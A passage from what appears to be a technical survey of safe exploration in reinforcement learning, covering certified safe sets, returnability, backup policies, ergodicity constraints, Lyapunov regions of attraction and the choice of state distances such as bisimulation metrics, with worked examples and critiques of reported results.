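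$$S_t^+ = \{s : u_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h \text{ for some } s' \in \mathcal X_{t-1}^+\}.$$

The pessimistic set $\mathcal X_t^-$ contains the states in $S_t^-$ that the agent can reach and return from, and the agent moves only within this set. The optimistic set $\mathcal X_t^+$ contains the states in $S_t^+$ that meet the same conditions, where $S_t^+$ is defined with upper bounds instead of lower ones.

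Murali and colleagues describe states outside $S_t^+$ as unsafe with high probability, but the rule doesn't establish that. Suppose the only state in the optimistic set has an upper bound of 0.1, with $h = 0$ and $L = 2$ per metre. A state 0.1 metres away fails the test because $0.1 - 2 \times 0.1 = -0.1$, which is below $h$. Its true value could still be as high as 0.3, so it may be safe even though the agent couldn't certify it from the first state.

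To choose where to measure next, the agent looks for certified states from which a single action leads to a state that is in the optimistic set but not yet in the pessimistic one. It goes to whichever of these certified states has the widest interval, measuring safety and reward along the way. If there are none, it goes to the certified state with the widest interval. Exploration ends when no interval in the certified region is wider than $2\bar b$, where $\bar b$ is a user-chosen accuracy that must be greater than $L\lambda$.

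**The two theorems.** The first states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state. The proof is again the certificate inequality, applied step by step from the seed. The second states that after exploration the agent's expected return is within

$$\frac{2\bar b}{1-\gamma}$$

of the best policy restricted to the safe space, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Their experiments use $\gamma = 0.99$, and since $\bar b$ must be greater than 0.08, the permitted shortfall is more than 16. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, so this is a fairly loose guarantee.

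The worst-case exploration time is also long. With $\bar b = 0.1$, the bound requires about 100 measurements for each of the 400 states. If two states can be up to 38 moves apart, exploration may take 1.5 million moves. Murali and colleagues expect it to be much faster in practice, because each measurement also gives information about neighbouring states.

Neither theorem establishes how much of the safe region the agent will certify. The second theorem also depends on the best policy staying inside the certified region, because the agent plans there. SafeMDP's theorem is stronger in this respect.

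Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with a version of SNO-MDP that stops expanding the safe set early, once the best plan leads into the region it has already certified. On a 20 × 20 grid with random safety values and rewards, neither algorithm entered an unsafe state, and both found similar rewards. CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations to expand its safe set, but each iteration took so much less computing time that the set grew faster overall.

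They then used a Martian terrain model, which they describe as a 40 × 40 grid. The safety threshold was a slope of 29 degrees, and a sixth of the squares were unsafe.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Entries into unsafe states | 0 | 1 |
| Computing time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time for collecting reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
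| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

Murali and colleagues report this as nearly three times as many safe states as the Gaussian-process baseline, but the printed numbers can't all be right. A 40 × 40 grid has 1,600 squares, and if a sixth are unsafe, only about 1,333 are safe, which is about twice the baseline's 674. Either the grid was larger than described, or the two counts measure something other than distinct safe squares. The baseline also stopped expanding early by design, so the comparison doesn't show how much the Gaussian process would have certified if it had continued.

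The advantage in computing time is large and probably real, since it agrees with the earlier results on the robot arm. It matters for a rover with a weak onboard computer. But driving to a measurement site may take longer than any of these calculations, and Murali and colleagues concede that their method needs more measurements.

The absence of violations is encouraging, but the theorem may not explain it. The Mars experiment used the same $L = 0.08$ as the random grid. If squares are one unit apart, this implies that the ground takes at least seven squares to change from level to a 29-degree slope, and the rim of a crater may well steepen faster.

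### Safe ground that the seed never reaches

SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP both assume that the set of states is finite, that the agent knows exactly where every action leads, that it is given a valid $L$, and that exploration begins in a safe seed. SafeMDP's proof, unlike CoLSafe-MDP's, also requires a bound on the function's roughness relative to the kernel. A robot whose wheels slip violates the assumption about actions, because a move between two certified squares might end in an uncertified one.

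Even when all the conditions hold, the agent will never find some of the safe ground. Suppose an unsafe state $x$ lies on the straight line between a certified state $s'$ and a safe state $s$. Since $g(x)$ is below $h$, the Lipschitz condition requires that

$$l(s') \le g(s') < h + L\,d(s',x) \le h + L\,d(s',s).$$

So $l(s') - L\,d(s',s)$ is below $h$, and the rule can't certify $s$ from $s'$. A certificate never reaches past an unsafe state. If an unsafe ditch completely surrounds a plateau, the rule can't certify any of the plateau from measurements outside the ditch, however safe the plateau is and however long the agent explores.

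An agent may also be unable to reach safe states even when the path to them is safe. Suppose a corridor is divided into 10-centimetre squares, $g$ is 0.1 above the threshold everywhere, and $L = 2$ per metre. Certifying the next square requires a margin of 0.2, so an agent at the entrance never goes in. A perfect sensor would not help, because with this $L$, a state with a margin of 0.1 could still be 10 centimetres from an unsafe one.

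A second seed on the far side would solve the problem for SafeOpt, because an engineer can load settings from either region, but a rover would still have to cross the ditch. Baumann and colleagues mention extensions of SafeOpt that search for separate safe regions.

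## Visited states as places to return to

SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP let a rover enter a new state only if it can get back to the states it certified earlier. The rover can therefore retreat to visited states as well as use them as evidence about their neighbours. In most work on this idea, a "known" state is one certified to be safe and to have a way back.

### Harmless now, with no way back

Suppose a wheeled robot can drive down slopes of up to 30 degrees but can climb slopes of only up to 10 degrees. In front of it is a pit with 20-degree sides and a flat, dry floor. A safety function based on slope gives the floor a perfect score. The risk $\rho^\pi$ of ending in an error state is also zero there, since a robot stuck in the pit forever suffers no damage. The designer has to require returnability separately to keep the robot out.

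Murali and colleagues define the returnable states recursively. The agent starts with its safe set and repeatedly adds every certified state from which one action leads into the set, until there are none left to add. Suppose the robot has certified its home, a track, the rim of the pit and the pit floor. Starting from home, the procedure adds the track and then the rim, but not the floor, because no action leads out of the pit. If the robot then sees a gentle ramp from the floor back to the track and certifies it from a distance, the procedure also adds the ramp and then the floor. The robot may now enter the pit, although it has never driven on the ramp.

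If wheels can slip, one action can have several outcomes. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) counts a state as returnable if the agent has a chance of getting back from it using only actions that cannot take it outside the states it trusts. The trip back may take arbitrarily long, but in a finite state space its expected length is finite.

### A backup policy for unknown states

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) approaches the problem from industrial control, where a learning agent must not damage the plant it runs. The paper defines damage using a threshold $\tau$ on the reward, and sorts states by which outcomes are still possible from them.

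| Class | Definition | For the robot on a table |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal transition | Its reward is below $\tau$ | Falling off |
| Supercritical state | No policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never follows | Rolling at full speed, one centimetre from the edge |
| Critical state | Not supercritical, but at least one action may cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state | Standing still, one centimetre from the edge |
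| Safe state | Neither critical nor supercritical | Standing in the middle |

A safe policy takes only actions that keep it in safe states, and from a critical state it reaches a safe one in finitely many steps without a fatal transition. These classes are defined by damage, so the pit floor counts as safe unless the designer assigns a reward below $\tau$ to being trapped. Fatal transitions count even when they are unlikely, so if a rare gust could bring a helicopter down wherever it flies, every state in the air is supercritical.

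Before trying an action $a$ in a state $s$, the agent estimates $R^\pi_{\min}(s,a)$, the lowest reward it would get if it took $a$ and then followed a backup policy $\pi$. It learns this function from earlier excursions and extrapolates to state-action pairs it has not tried. A poor backup policy can make an action unacceptable that would be acceptable with a good one.

When the agent reaches an unknown state, meaning one where it lacks the experience to choose a safe action, the backup policy takes over. It must avoid fatal transitions in a state the agent knows nothing about, and it must bring the system back to familiar ground. PI-SRL relies on its baseline controller in the same way. Many plants already have a cautious controller with this ability. Where there is none, Hans and colleagues propose learning a backup policy from recorded data with the rule

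$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\Big[R(s,a,s'),\ \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a')\Big].$$

An ordinary learner maximises the sum of rewards, so it may accept one terrible reward in exchange for many good ones. This rule instead maximises the worst reward still to come. However, a policy learned this way is only as reliable as its training data, and the agent uses it precisely in states that the agent's own data do not cover.

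They tested the method on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and strong humming damages the turbine. The agent can raise or lower the fuel $f$ by 0.05 per step or leave it alone. The humming $h$ and the reward follow

$$h_{t+1} = \max\!\left(2f_{t+1}h_t,\ \tfrac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right), \qquad r_t = 4f_{t+1}^2 - \left(\frac{h_{t+1} - f_{t+1}/5}{5}\right)^2,$$

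and a reward below −1 is fatal. A turbine with fuel at 0.9 and humming at 3 seems to be doing very well, with a reward of about 2.9. But if the agent now cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming still rises to 5.1, 8.2 and 12.2, and the rewards fall to 1.9, 0 and −3.6. No other sequence of actions avoids a fatal transition either, so the state was supercritical all along. An agent that looked only at the present reward would not notice.

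The agent explored outwards from its starting state in levels, trying every action it considered safe at one level before moving to the next. It made no fatal transitions with either a hand-written backup policy or one learned from 324 transitions recorded by a teacher. It explored less with the learned policy, because that policy was weaker and the agent rejected more actions. In both cases, one learning method could still find the optimal policy from the data. The problem is small and deterministic, with two state variables. Hans and colleagues leave open how to estimate the error of the safety function, and without such an estimate the agent can't tell whether its extrapolations are reliable.

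### Safety as preserved ergodicity

A Markov decision process is ergodic if, from any state, some policy eventually reaches any other state. Every mistake is then reversible. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel point out that authors usually present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although a crashed robot helicopter cannot recover on its own. They instead require the agent to explore only in ways that probably keep a return possible.

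The agent has a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities $P$. It leaves a home state $s_0$ under an exploration policy $\pi_o$, and at a random time $T$ somebody recalls it. The policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$E_\beta\, E^P_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[E^P_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\Big] \ge \delta.$$

Here $S_T$ is the agent's state when it is recalled, and $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 otherwise. So the left side is the probability of getting home. A user who sets $\delta$ to 0.98 accepts a 2% chance of losing the robot.

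Moldovan and Abbeel reject three simpler definitions, and each would get a robot into trouble:

- A list of safe states and actions is not enough, because safety also depends on how often the agent uses them. If crossing a bridge traps the robot one time in ten, two crossings leave an 81% chance of getting home and three leave 73%. At $\delta = 0.8$, the same crossing is acceptable twice but not three times.
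- It is not enough that a way back certainly exists. If one of two ramps leads home and the other into a trap, and the robot can't tell which is which, it should not go down.
- Planning with average transition probabilities is not enough. Suppose a slope is either always climbable or never climbable, with equal probability. In the average model each attempt succeeds half the time, so a persistent robot is certain to get out. In reality it stays there for ever in half of all cases.

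Imposing the constraint exactly is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this with 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause needs at least one of three conditions to hold. They build a maze with one layer of three states per clause and home behind the last layer. The agent can move on from a state only if the corresponding condition is true, and its belief gives every assignment equal probability. An agent that leaves home for the start of the maze can get back only if some assignment lets it through every layer, which is exactly when the clauses are satisfiable. Strictly, this shows that checking one particular trip is hard. Their theorem is about whether *any* safe policy exists, and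 in their construction one always does, because the agent can stay at home.

Their approximation plans with the average transition probabilities after all, but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from every action:

$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} E_\beta\big[\min(0,\ P_{s,a,s'} - E_\beta[P_{s,a,s'}])\big].$$

The result is a lower bound on the probability of getting home. For a slope that is climbable with probability $q$, the penalty is $2q(1-q)$ per attempt, and the bound $v$ satisfies

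$$v = -2q(1-q) + q + (1-q)v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = 2q - 1.$$

With $q = 0.5$ the bound is 0, which removes the false certainty of the average model. With $q = 0.8$ the bound is 0.6. This matches one of the paper's grid worlds, where a move was safe with probability 0.8 but the agent made it only when $\delta$ was 0.6 or lower. The agent first computes the best return policy under these penalties, then the best exploration policy that keeps the bound above $\delta$. It replans after every step and treats its current position as the new home, so $\delta$ applies to each plan and not to the whole run.

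They hold that learning about state-action pairs before visiting them is critical for safety. Most exploration methods treat the uncertainty about each pair as independent, which makes the computation easier. An agent using such a method can learn whether it can climb out of a pit only by entering the pit and trying. If its beliefs are correlated, it can learn about several moves from one observation. In the grid worlds, the agent sees the heights of the neighbouring squares, so before it moves down to one, it can compare the two heights to work out whether it could climb back.

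They also simulated a rover on two square kilometres of Martian terrain, divided into 20-metre squares. It could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. After 15,000 steps, the agents had reduced the entropy of their height maps, a measure of how much was still uncertain, by the following amounts:

| Safety level $\delta$ | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
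| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average model without the penalty did equally badly, even at a level of 0.98. So in terrain with traps, caution can speed up exploration. At a level of 1.0, however, the rover could not explore at all. Lowering the level from 0.98 to 0.70 brought a large gain, but few mission planners would accept a 30% chance of losing the rover.

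### Returning when the transitions are unknown

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) does not use a probabilistic belief. Its agent doesn't know where its actions lead and has no safety function. A state is safe if the agent can be certain of returning from it to the safe seed.

They keep the assumption that similar actions in nearby states have similar effects, in the form of the Lipschitz condition on the dynamics, but they do not assume that nearby states have similar best actions. The designer supplies two constants in advance, $L_s$ for a change of state and $L_a$ for a change of action. As in SEE, every observed transition rules out outcomes for other state-action pairs. If the agent has seen action $a'$ lead from $s'$ to $s''$, the outcome of $(s,a)$ must lie within $L_s d(s,s') + L_a d(a,a')$ of $s''$.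 The agent adds a state to the safe set if, for at least one action, every possible outcome is already in the set. It repeats this until it can add no more states.

In one of the two simulations, a robot jumps along a line that is dry between −3 and 3 and muddy farther out. On dry ground, a jump of $a$ moves the robot by exactly $a$. The mud shortens every jump by a fraction that grows with distance from 0, and from 9 onwards in either direction the robot can't move at all. The seed is the dry stretch, $L_a$ is 1 and $L_s$ is 3. Suppose the robot knows that a jump of −3 takes it from 3 to 0, and that a jump of 3 takes it from −3 to 0. Position 4 is 1 away from position 3, so a jump of −3 from there must land within $3 \times 1 = 3$ of 0, which is inside the seed. Every position up to 4 is therefore safe, and by symmetry so is every position down to −4. The robot can use this larger set to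 certify a little more in the next round, but the rounds converge at 4.5, and to get farther it has to make new jumps.

To choose a jump, the agent estimates how much each uncertain action would reduce its uncertainty about all state-action pairs, and divides that by the number of moves needed to get there and try it. In the mud, an agent that acted at random learned quickly but got stuck after a few jumps. The other agents took only safe actions, and the one that maximised uncertainty reduction enlarged its safe set most efficiently. That agent also did best in the other simulation, on hilly ground, but no agent certified the whole returnable area within 600 actions. Random exploration did no harm there, because the jumps were short and the slopes mostly pushed the robot back to the centre, and it did better than choosing safe actions at random.

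The guarantee is attractive because it involves no probability, but it requires correct constants and deterministic dynamics. Bıyık and colleagues note that the number of states on the boundary of the safe set grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and both of their examples are one-dimensional.

### Controllers that return from a whole region

In a continuous space, an agent can't list every state and search for a path back from each. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) instead uses a region of attraction, a set of states from which a given controller brings the system to a goal state without leaving the set. If the agent tries an action and stays in the region, the controller can return it to the goal state.

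To find such a region, they use a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If the controller lowers $v$ at every step from every state with $v(x) \le c$, the system can't leave this region and must end up at the goal. The energy of a mechanical system is often a good choice for $v$.

The agent doesn't know the dynamics exactly, so it needs an upper bound $u_n(x,\pi(x))$ on the next value of $v$, which it gets from a calibrated model. It checks the states of a grid, chosen so that every state lies within $\tau$ of a grid state (here $\tau$ is a distance and not a reward threshold). For each grid state with $v(x) \le c$, it requires

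$$u_n(x,\pi(x)) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau, \qquad L_{\Delta v} = L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_v,$$

where $L_v$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of $v$, the dynamics and the controller. The extra margin covers the states between the grid points. With $L_v = 1$, $L_f = 1.1$, $L_\pi = 2$ and $\tau = 0.01$, it is 0.043. At a grid state with $v = 0.5$, a predicted next value of 0.40 with an error of at most 0.05 passes the test, and an error of 0.06 fails it.

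If all the grid states pass, the whole set is a region of attraction with probability at least $1-\delta$. The agent can then collect data inside the region, improve its model, and look for the controller with the largest region. Berkenkamp and colleagues optimised a neural-network controller for a simulated inverted pendulum without the pendulum ever falling over. They assume deterministic dynamics, a given Lyapunov function and an initial controller that already works near the goal. Very close to the goal, $v$ can be smaller than the margin, so the test can't succeed there and the agent has to rely on the initial controller.

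### Planning each trip with its way back

A region of attraction belongs to one controller. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, plan a separate trip for every measurement. The agent knows its dynamics but not the safety function, for which it has a Gaussian process with a lower bound $l_n$ and an upper bound $u_n$. Before it moves, it must find a trajectory that

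- starts at its present state and follows the dynamics;
- stays in states with $l_n(x) \ge 0$ throughout;
- passes through a state where the gap between $u_n$ and $l_n$ is at least $\epsilon$, so that a measurement there is informative;
- ends in the safe set within a time limit $T$.

The SageMPC algorithm carries out its plan only as far as the measurement, then replans from there. If no new trip is worthwhile, it returns by following the rest of the old plan. The agent therefore always has a way back but seldom needs to use it.

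With probability at least $1-p$, where the user chooses the failure probability $p$, the agent never enters an unsafe state. In the method's simplest form, the agent also explores everything it could safely reach and return from, up to the accuracy $\epsilon$, in finite time. This exploration guarantee requires that the agent can get arbitrarily close to the boundary of the certified region and still turn back. Prajapat and colleagues show why with a pendulum that can rotate in only one direction. The pendulum has to approach an obstacle to learn about it, but it can't reverse, so it can stay safe only by not exploring.

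In simulation, a unicycle-like robot explored ten random environments safely in all 40 runs of each variant of the method. A simulated car also drove around obstacles without violating the constraint. For the car, "home" was any state in which it stood still on certified ground, so returning only required braking. This definition alone would let the car stop at the bottom of a pit it couldn't leave, but the theory excludes that by assuming that the agent can drive between any two states of the safe set through certified states. As with SafeMDP, the simulations were less conservative than the theorem requires. They used about 1.7 standard deviations for the bounds and checked safety only at separate points along each trajectory.

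*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) considers the opposite case, where the constraints are known and the dynamics are not. Its algorithm, SageDynX, keeps a set of all the dynamics still plausible. It accepts a plan only if the system would satisfy the constraints and end in the safe set under all of these dynamics and any noise within fixed limits.

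The agent now can't be sure of reaching the place where it wants to measure, but it learns something either way. If the real trajectory stays close to the planned one, the agent gets its measurement. If it strays, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, where the agent has just collected data. The definition of "close" has to allow for one-step errors building up over the trip. With a Lipschitz constant of 1.1, model error and noise that together come to one millimetre per step allow a deviation of more than a metre after 50 steps, so long trips back are a disadvantage in unstable systems.

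In simulated car racing and drone flight, SageDynX accumulated about a tenth as much tracking error as two simpler methods, with error measured relative to an agent that knew the dynamics. It planned for the car in about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time control. Like its predecessor, it starts from a safe set that the designer provides, and it needs a controller that keeps the system there under all plausible dynamics.

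### When the way back is itself an inference

The robot at the rim of the pit has driven on the track and the rim. If it drives down to the floor, it has to return over the ramp, which it has only inferred to be safe. Reaching the floor doesn't help much, because the trip down shows only that the robot can go down. This is a minor problem when motion is reversible. A car that creeps forward can back up over the ground it has just covered, so each advance takes it over only a short untested stretch. The whole way back may be untested if the motion can't be reversed.

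How much this matters depends on whether the inferences fail together. Suppose the ramp has five stretches, each climbable with probability 0.95. If the stretches are independent, the robot gets home with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. If they share the same soil, so that all are climbable or none are, the probability is 0.95. Now suppose there are two alternative ramps, each climbable with probability 0.8. The probability that at least one works is 0.96 if they are independent, but only 0.8 if they share the same soil. A designer who wrongly assumes independence will therefore underestimate the chance of getting home by a long route and overestimate how much a spare route helps.

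SageMPC and SageDynX don't need to multiply probabilities, because all of each method's bounds hold at the same time with the stated probability. A long route back is then no riskier than a short one, provided the model is right. The proof for SageMPC also relies on the agent never withdrawing a state's certificate, so that the old plan for getting back stays valid. In the simulations, however, Prajapat and colleagues used only the latest bounds, which can get worse after a surprising measurement. A state on the route back could then lose its certificate while the agent is out.

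A wrong Lipschitz constant is worse, because each certificate relies on earlier ones. Suppose the designer of the jumping robot estimates $L_s$ from jumps on dry ground, where two robots that make the same jump stay the same distance apart. The estimate is then 1. From the same two jumps as before, the robot now certifies every position up to 6 in the first round, because a jump of −3 from there would supposedly land within 3 of the centre. In the second round it uses these positions as places to return to and certifies everything up to 9, then 12, and so on without end. It may then jump from 3 to 9 and get permanently stuck in the mud. Bıyık and colleagues used the correct value of 3, which they could calculate from their simulator's equations.

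## Choosing the distance between states

All of these methods need a distance between states, and somebody has to choose it. A different choice can turn a known state into an unknown one even though nothing about the robot has changed.

### Units, angles and walls

Suppose a robot's state consists of its position along a track, its speed and its heading. It is at 2.0 metres, moving at 1.0 metres per second, with a heading of 0.1 radians. Its memory contains two cases:

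- A: 2.3 m, 1.1 m/s, 0.1 rad
- B: 2.1 m, 1.0 m/s, 0.6 rad

The distance to A is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.32$ and the distance to B is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.51$, so the robot copies the action stored with A. If the designer records the position in centimetres and keeps the other units the same, the distances become about 30 and 10, and the robot copies the action stored with B.

PI-SRL sets $\theta$ to the baseline's average step, but this doesn't solve the problem. Say each step of the baseline changes the position by 0.2 metres and the heading by 0.3 radians:

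| Unit of position | Distance to A | Distance to B | $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Centimetres | 30.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

If memory held only A, the robot's state would be known when lengths are measured in metres and unknown when they are measured in centimetres, and the reverse would be true if memory held only B.

Multiplying all three variables by the same factor would change nothing, because $\theta$ would grow along with the distances. The variables' relative scale matters, meaning how many metres count as much as one radian. Designers often divide each variable by its range in the data, which removes the units but makes the relative scale depend on where the robot has been. After a trip down a ten-metre corridor, ten centimetres would count a tenth as much as when the data covered only a one-metre table, although the robot would be no farther from the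 table's edge.

Angles need separate treatment because they wrap around. Headings of 3.1 and −3.1 radians differ by 6.2 when subtracted, but the robot only has to turn 0.08 radians, or about 5 degrees, to get from one to the other. Measuring the shorter way round the circle fixes this. Without the correction, familiar headings look unknown, which is mostly a nuisance.

A thin wall causes the more dangerous mistake. Two points on opposite sides of it may be only two centimetres apart in Euclidean distance. If the case stored on the far side is "drive forward half a metre", away from the wall, a robot on the near side with the same heading will drive into the wall. The camera-based distance of Kakade and colleagues avoids this because neither point is visible from the other. The length of the shortest route around the wall would also work, but both distances require knowing where the wall is.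 Travel distance is also poorly suited to one-way terrain, because a metric must be the same in both directions. A robot can roll a metre from the rim of a pit to its floor and be unable to get back.

### What θ meant in the four PI-SRL tasks

The thresholds in García and Fernández's four tasks ranged from 0.01 for parking to 100 for the business simulator. These values can't be used to compare how lenient the agents were, because the simulator's variables include material costs and economic productivity, which share no unit with each other or with the position of a car. García and Fernández call $\theta$ domain-dependent when they explain how to set it, yet conclude that their notion of risk is domain-independent. The same rule for calculating $\theta$ applies across tasks, but each task needs its own value.

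The parking threshold is a fiftieth of the half metre that the car covers per step, so García and Fernández presumably rescaled the state before computing distances, although they describe normalising functions only for rewards and charts. The steering noise also suggests rescaling. When the car is driving nearly straight, a typical error changes its heading by about 0.02 radians in one step. In raw units, that alone would exceed the threshold and the baseline would have to keep taking over, but the agent soon needed it only rarely.

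For the helicopter, the state mixes metres, metres per second, radians per second and the components of a quaternion, a set of numbers that encodes a rotation. A tilt of angle $\varphi$ about one axis appears in the quaternion as $\sin(\varphi/2)$. If García and Fernández did not rescale these variables, the single threshold of 0.3 meant very different things for each:

| Variable | Crash limit | $\theta$ as a share of the limit |
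|---|---|---|
| Position | 20 m | 1.5% |
| Velocity | 5 m/s | 6% |
| Angular rate | 12.6 rad/s | 2.4% |
| Tilt | 30°, or 0.26 as a quaternion component | 116% |

A helicopter tilted by 34 degrees has crashed by the simulator's rules, but its state would still count as known if memory held an upright state that was otherwise identical. A harmless drift of 40 centimetres from the nearest stored state would make the helicopter's state unknown. The copied policy did not crash, probably because its stored states were concentrated around the target and far from all the limits.

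### Covering twelve dimensions

The covering number, which limits exploration time in Metric-E3, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Cutting every side of a unit cube into pieces of length 0.1 gives $10^3 = 1{,}000$ cells in three dimensions and $10^{12}$ in twelve. A robot that entered ten new cells every second would finish the three-dimensional cube in 100 seconds and the twelve-dimensional one in about 3,200 years.

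The helicopter's memory could hold at most 49,735 cases, enough to fill one cell in 20 million at one case per cell. Dividing all 12 variables into halves gives $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ cells, but dividing them into thirds gives $3^{12} = 531{,}441$, which is over the limit. To spread the cases evenly over the whole cube, the designer could therefore divide most variables only into halves. Being near a stored state would then mean little more than being in the same half of the range for most variables.

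The copy could still hover because the controller keeps the helicopter close to its target. The states it reaches therefore fill only a tiny part of the cube, which a modest memory can cover. Almost every state outside that part is unknown, whether dangerous or not, so the label mainly indicates whether the helicopter is flying where it usually flies.

Every irrelevant variable makes this worse. Adding battery voltage to the state, for example, would multiply the number of cells by ten and push otherwise identical situations apart. Leaving out a relevant variable is more dangerous. If the state doesn't include moisture, the distance between a wet spot and the same spot when dry is zero.

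### The circularity objection

A distance suited to judging safety must already reflect the dynamics that exploration is meant to discover. On the table with the wet patch, such a distance would be large between a wet spot and a dry spot a centimetre apart, and small between dry spots even on opposite halves of the table. To construct it, the designer has to know where the patch is and that wheels slip on it, which is what the robot is exploring to find out.

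The Lipschitz methods limit the harm from a badly chosen distance. Suppose safety can fall by 0.1 per metre of position and by 5 per radian of heading. With Euclidean distance in metres and radians, $L$ must be about 5. From a state with a safety margin of 0.5, the method can then certify only states within a distance of 0.1, although a change of position alone would have been safe up to 5 metres away. So a badly chosen distance slows exploration if $L$ is right, while in PI-SRL it can cause a deadly state to be classified as known. But whether $L$ is right depends on places the agent hasn't visited, so the objection now applies to $L$.

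García and Fernández acknowledge that Euclidean distance doesn't suit many problems and call learned distances desirable, though outside the scope of their study. The obvious approach is to learn the distance from how states behave.

### Bisimulation metrics

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, work that dates back to 2004, defined distances of this kind using bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities into the same groups of equivalent states. This is all or nothing, as the slightest difference in reward separates two states. A bisimulation metric makes it gradual. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives it as the unique solution of

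$$d(x,y) = \max_a \Big( |r_x^a - r_y^a| + \gamma\, W_d(P_x^a, P_y^a) \Big),$$

where $r_x^a$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $x$, $P_x^a$ is the distribution of next states, and $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, with $d$ itself measuring how far probability has to travel. Since $d$ appears on both sides, one starts with zero for every pair and applies the formula repeatedly. Each round reduces the remaining error by at least the factor $\gamma$.

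Suppose a robot on the floor gets −1 per step for ever, a parked robot gets 0 for ever, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The distance between these two outcomes satisfies $d = 1 + 0.9d$, so it is 10. On a dry spot, braking parks the robot. On a wet spot a centimetre away, braking sends it over the edge one time in three. If no other action separates the spots more, their distance is

$$0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 10 = 3.$$

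Two dry spots where every action has equivalent consequences are at distance 0, however far apart they are on the table. This makes $d$ a pseudometric, because a metric can't be zero between different states. The optimal values of two states differ by at most $d$, so the Lipschitz constant for values is known to be 1.

This is the distance the designer wanted, but the formula requires the rewards and transition probabilities of both states. To calculate the 3, the robot must already know that it slides off the wet spot a third of the time, in which case it no longer needs the distance. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) extends the construction to infinite state spaces, but the circularity objection still applies to the exact metric.

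The discount factor also makes the distance less useful for safety. With a discount factor of 0.9, if one state is certain to lead to a fall 50 steps later and another doesn't, the difference adds only about $0.9^{50} \times 10 \approx 0.05$ to the distance between them. Theorists are still working on versions without discounting, as in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026).

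In practice, researchers train a neural network $\phi$ to approximate the metric. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the usual approach, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\|\phi(s_i) - \phi(s_j)\| - d^\pi(s_i,s_j)\big)^2\Big].$$

The network turns each observation into a point, and the distances between points should match the bisimulation distances. It can also place unvisited states, but only by generalising from its training data. If a wet patch looks like dry floor to the robot's sensors, the network will place it near the points for dry floor.

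The superscript $\pi$ means that this version compares states under only one policy. If the robot creeps over wet and dry floor at the same slow speed, the wet and dry states can be at distance 0, even though they would differ under hard braking. A safe explorer needs to know about such untried actions. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also criticises the policy-based definition for failing to capture certain scenarios and keeping its weights fixed throughout the calculation. The paper instead compares state-action pairs using adaptive weights, and reports much better performance on simulated control tasks. Comparing pairs also suits safety better, but good task performance is not evidence that the distance separates safe actions from unsafe ones.

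Learned distances can also fail in training. According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a well-known method called DBC is prone to "explosions" and "collapses" of its points. If an agent with a fixed threshold used such a distance, a collapse would make it treat every state as known, including the deadly ones.

The objection is weaker if the distance comes from a simulator, where falls do no damage. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) concerns distances between states of different decision processes, the kind of comparison needed to relate a simulator to a real robot. But someone still has to establish that the real robot slips in the same places as the simulated one.

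### The Delft metrics

Designers can also build what they know about a system into the distance by hand. Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016) do this for two simulated aircraft in *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*. They divide the state space into tiles and assume a bounding model, which gives a range of possible next states for every action. For each action, the controller predicts the set of tiles the aircraft could end up in after holding that action for three to five time steps. It then picks the action whose set has the best score.

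Their proximity metric favours sets close to visited tiles. If $n_i$ and $n'_i$ are the positions of two tiles along dimension $i$, the distance between them is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \rho_i^2\,(n_i - n'_i)^2},$$

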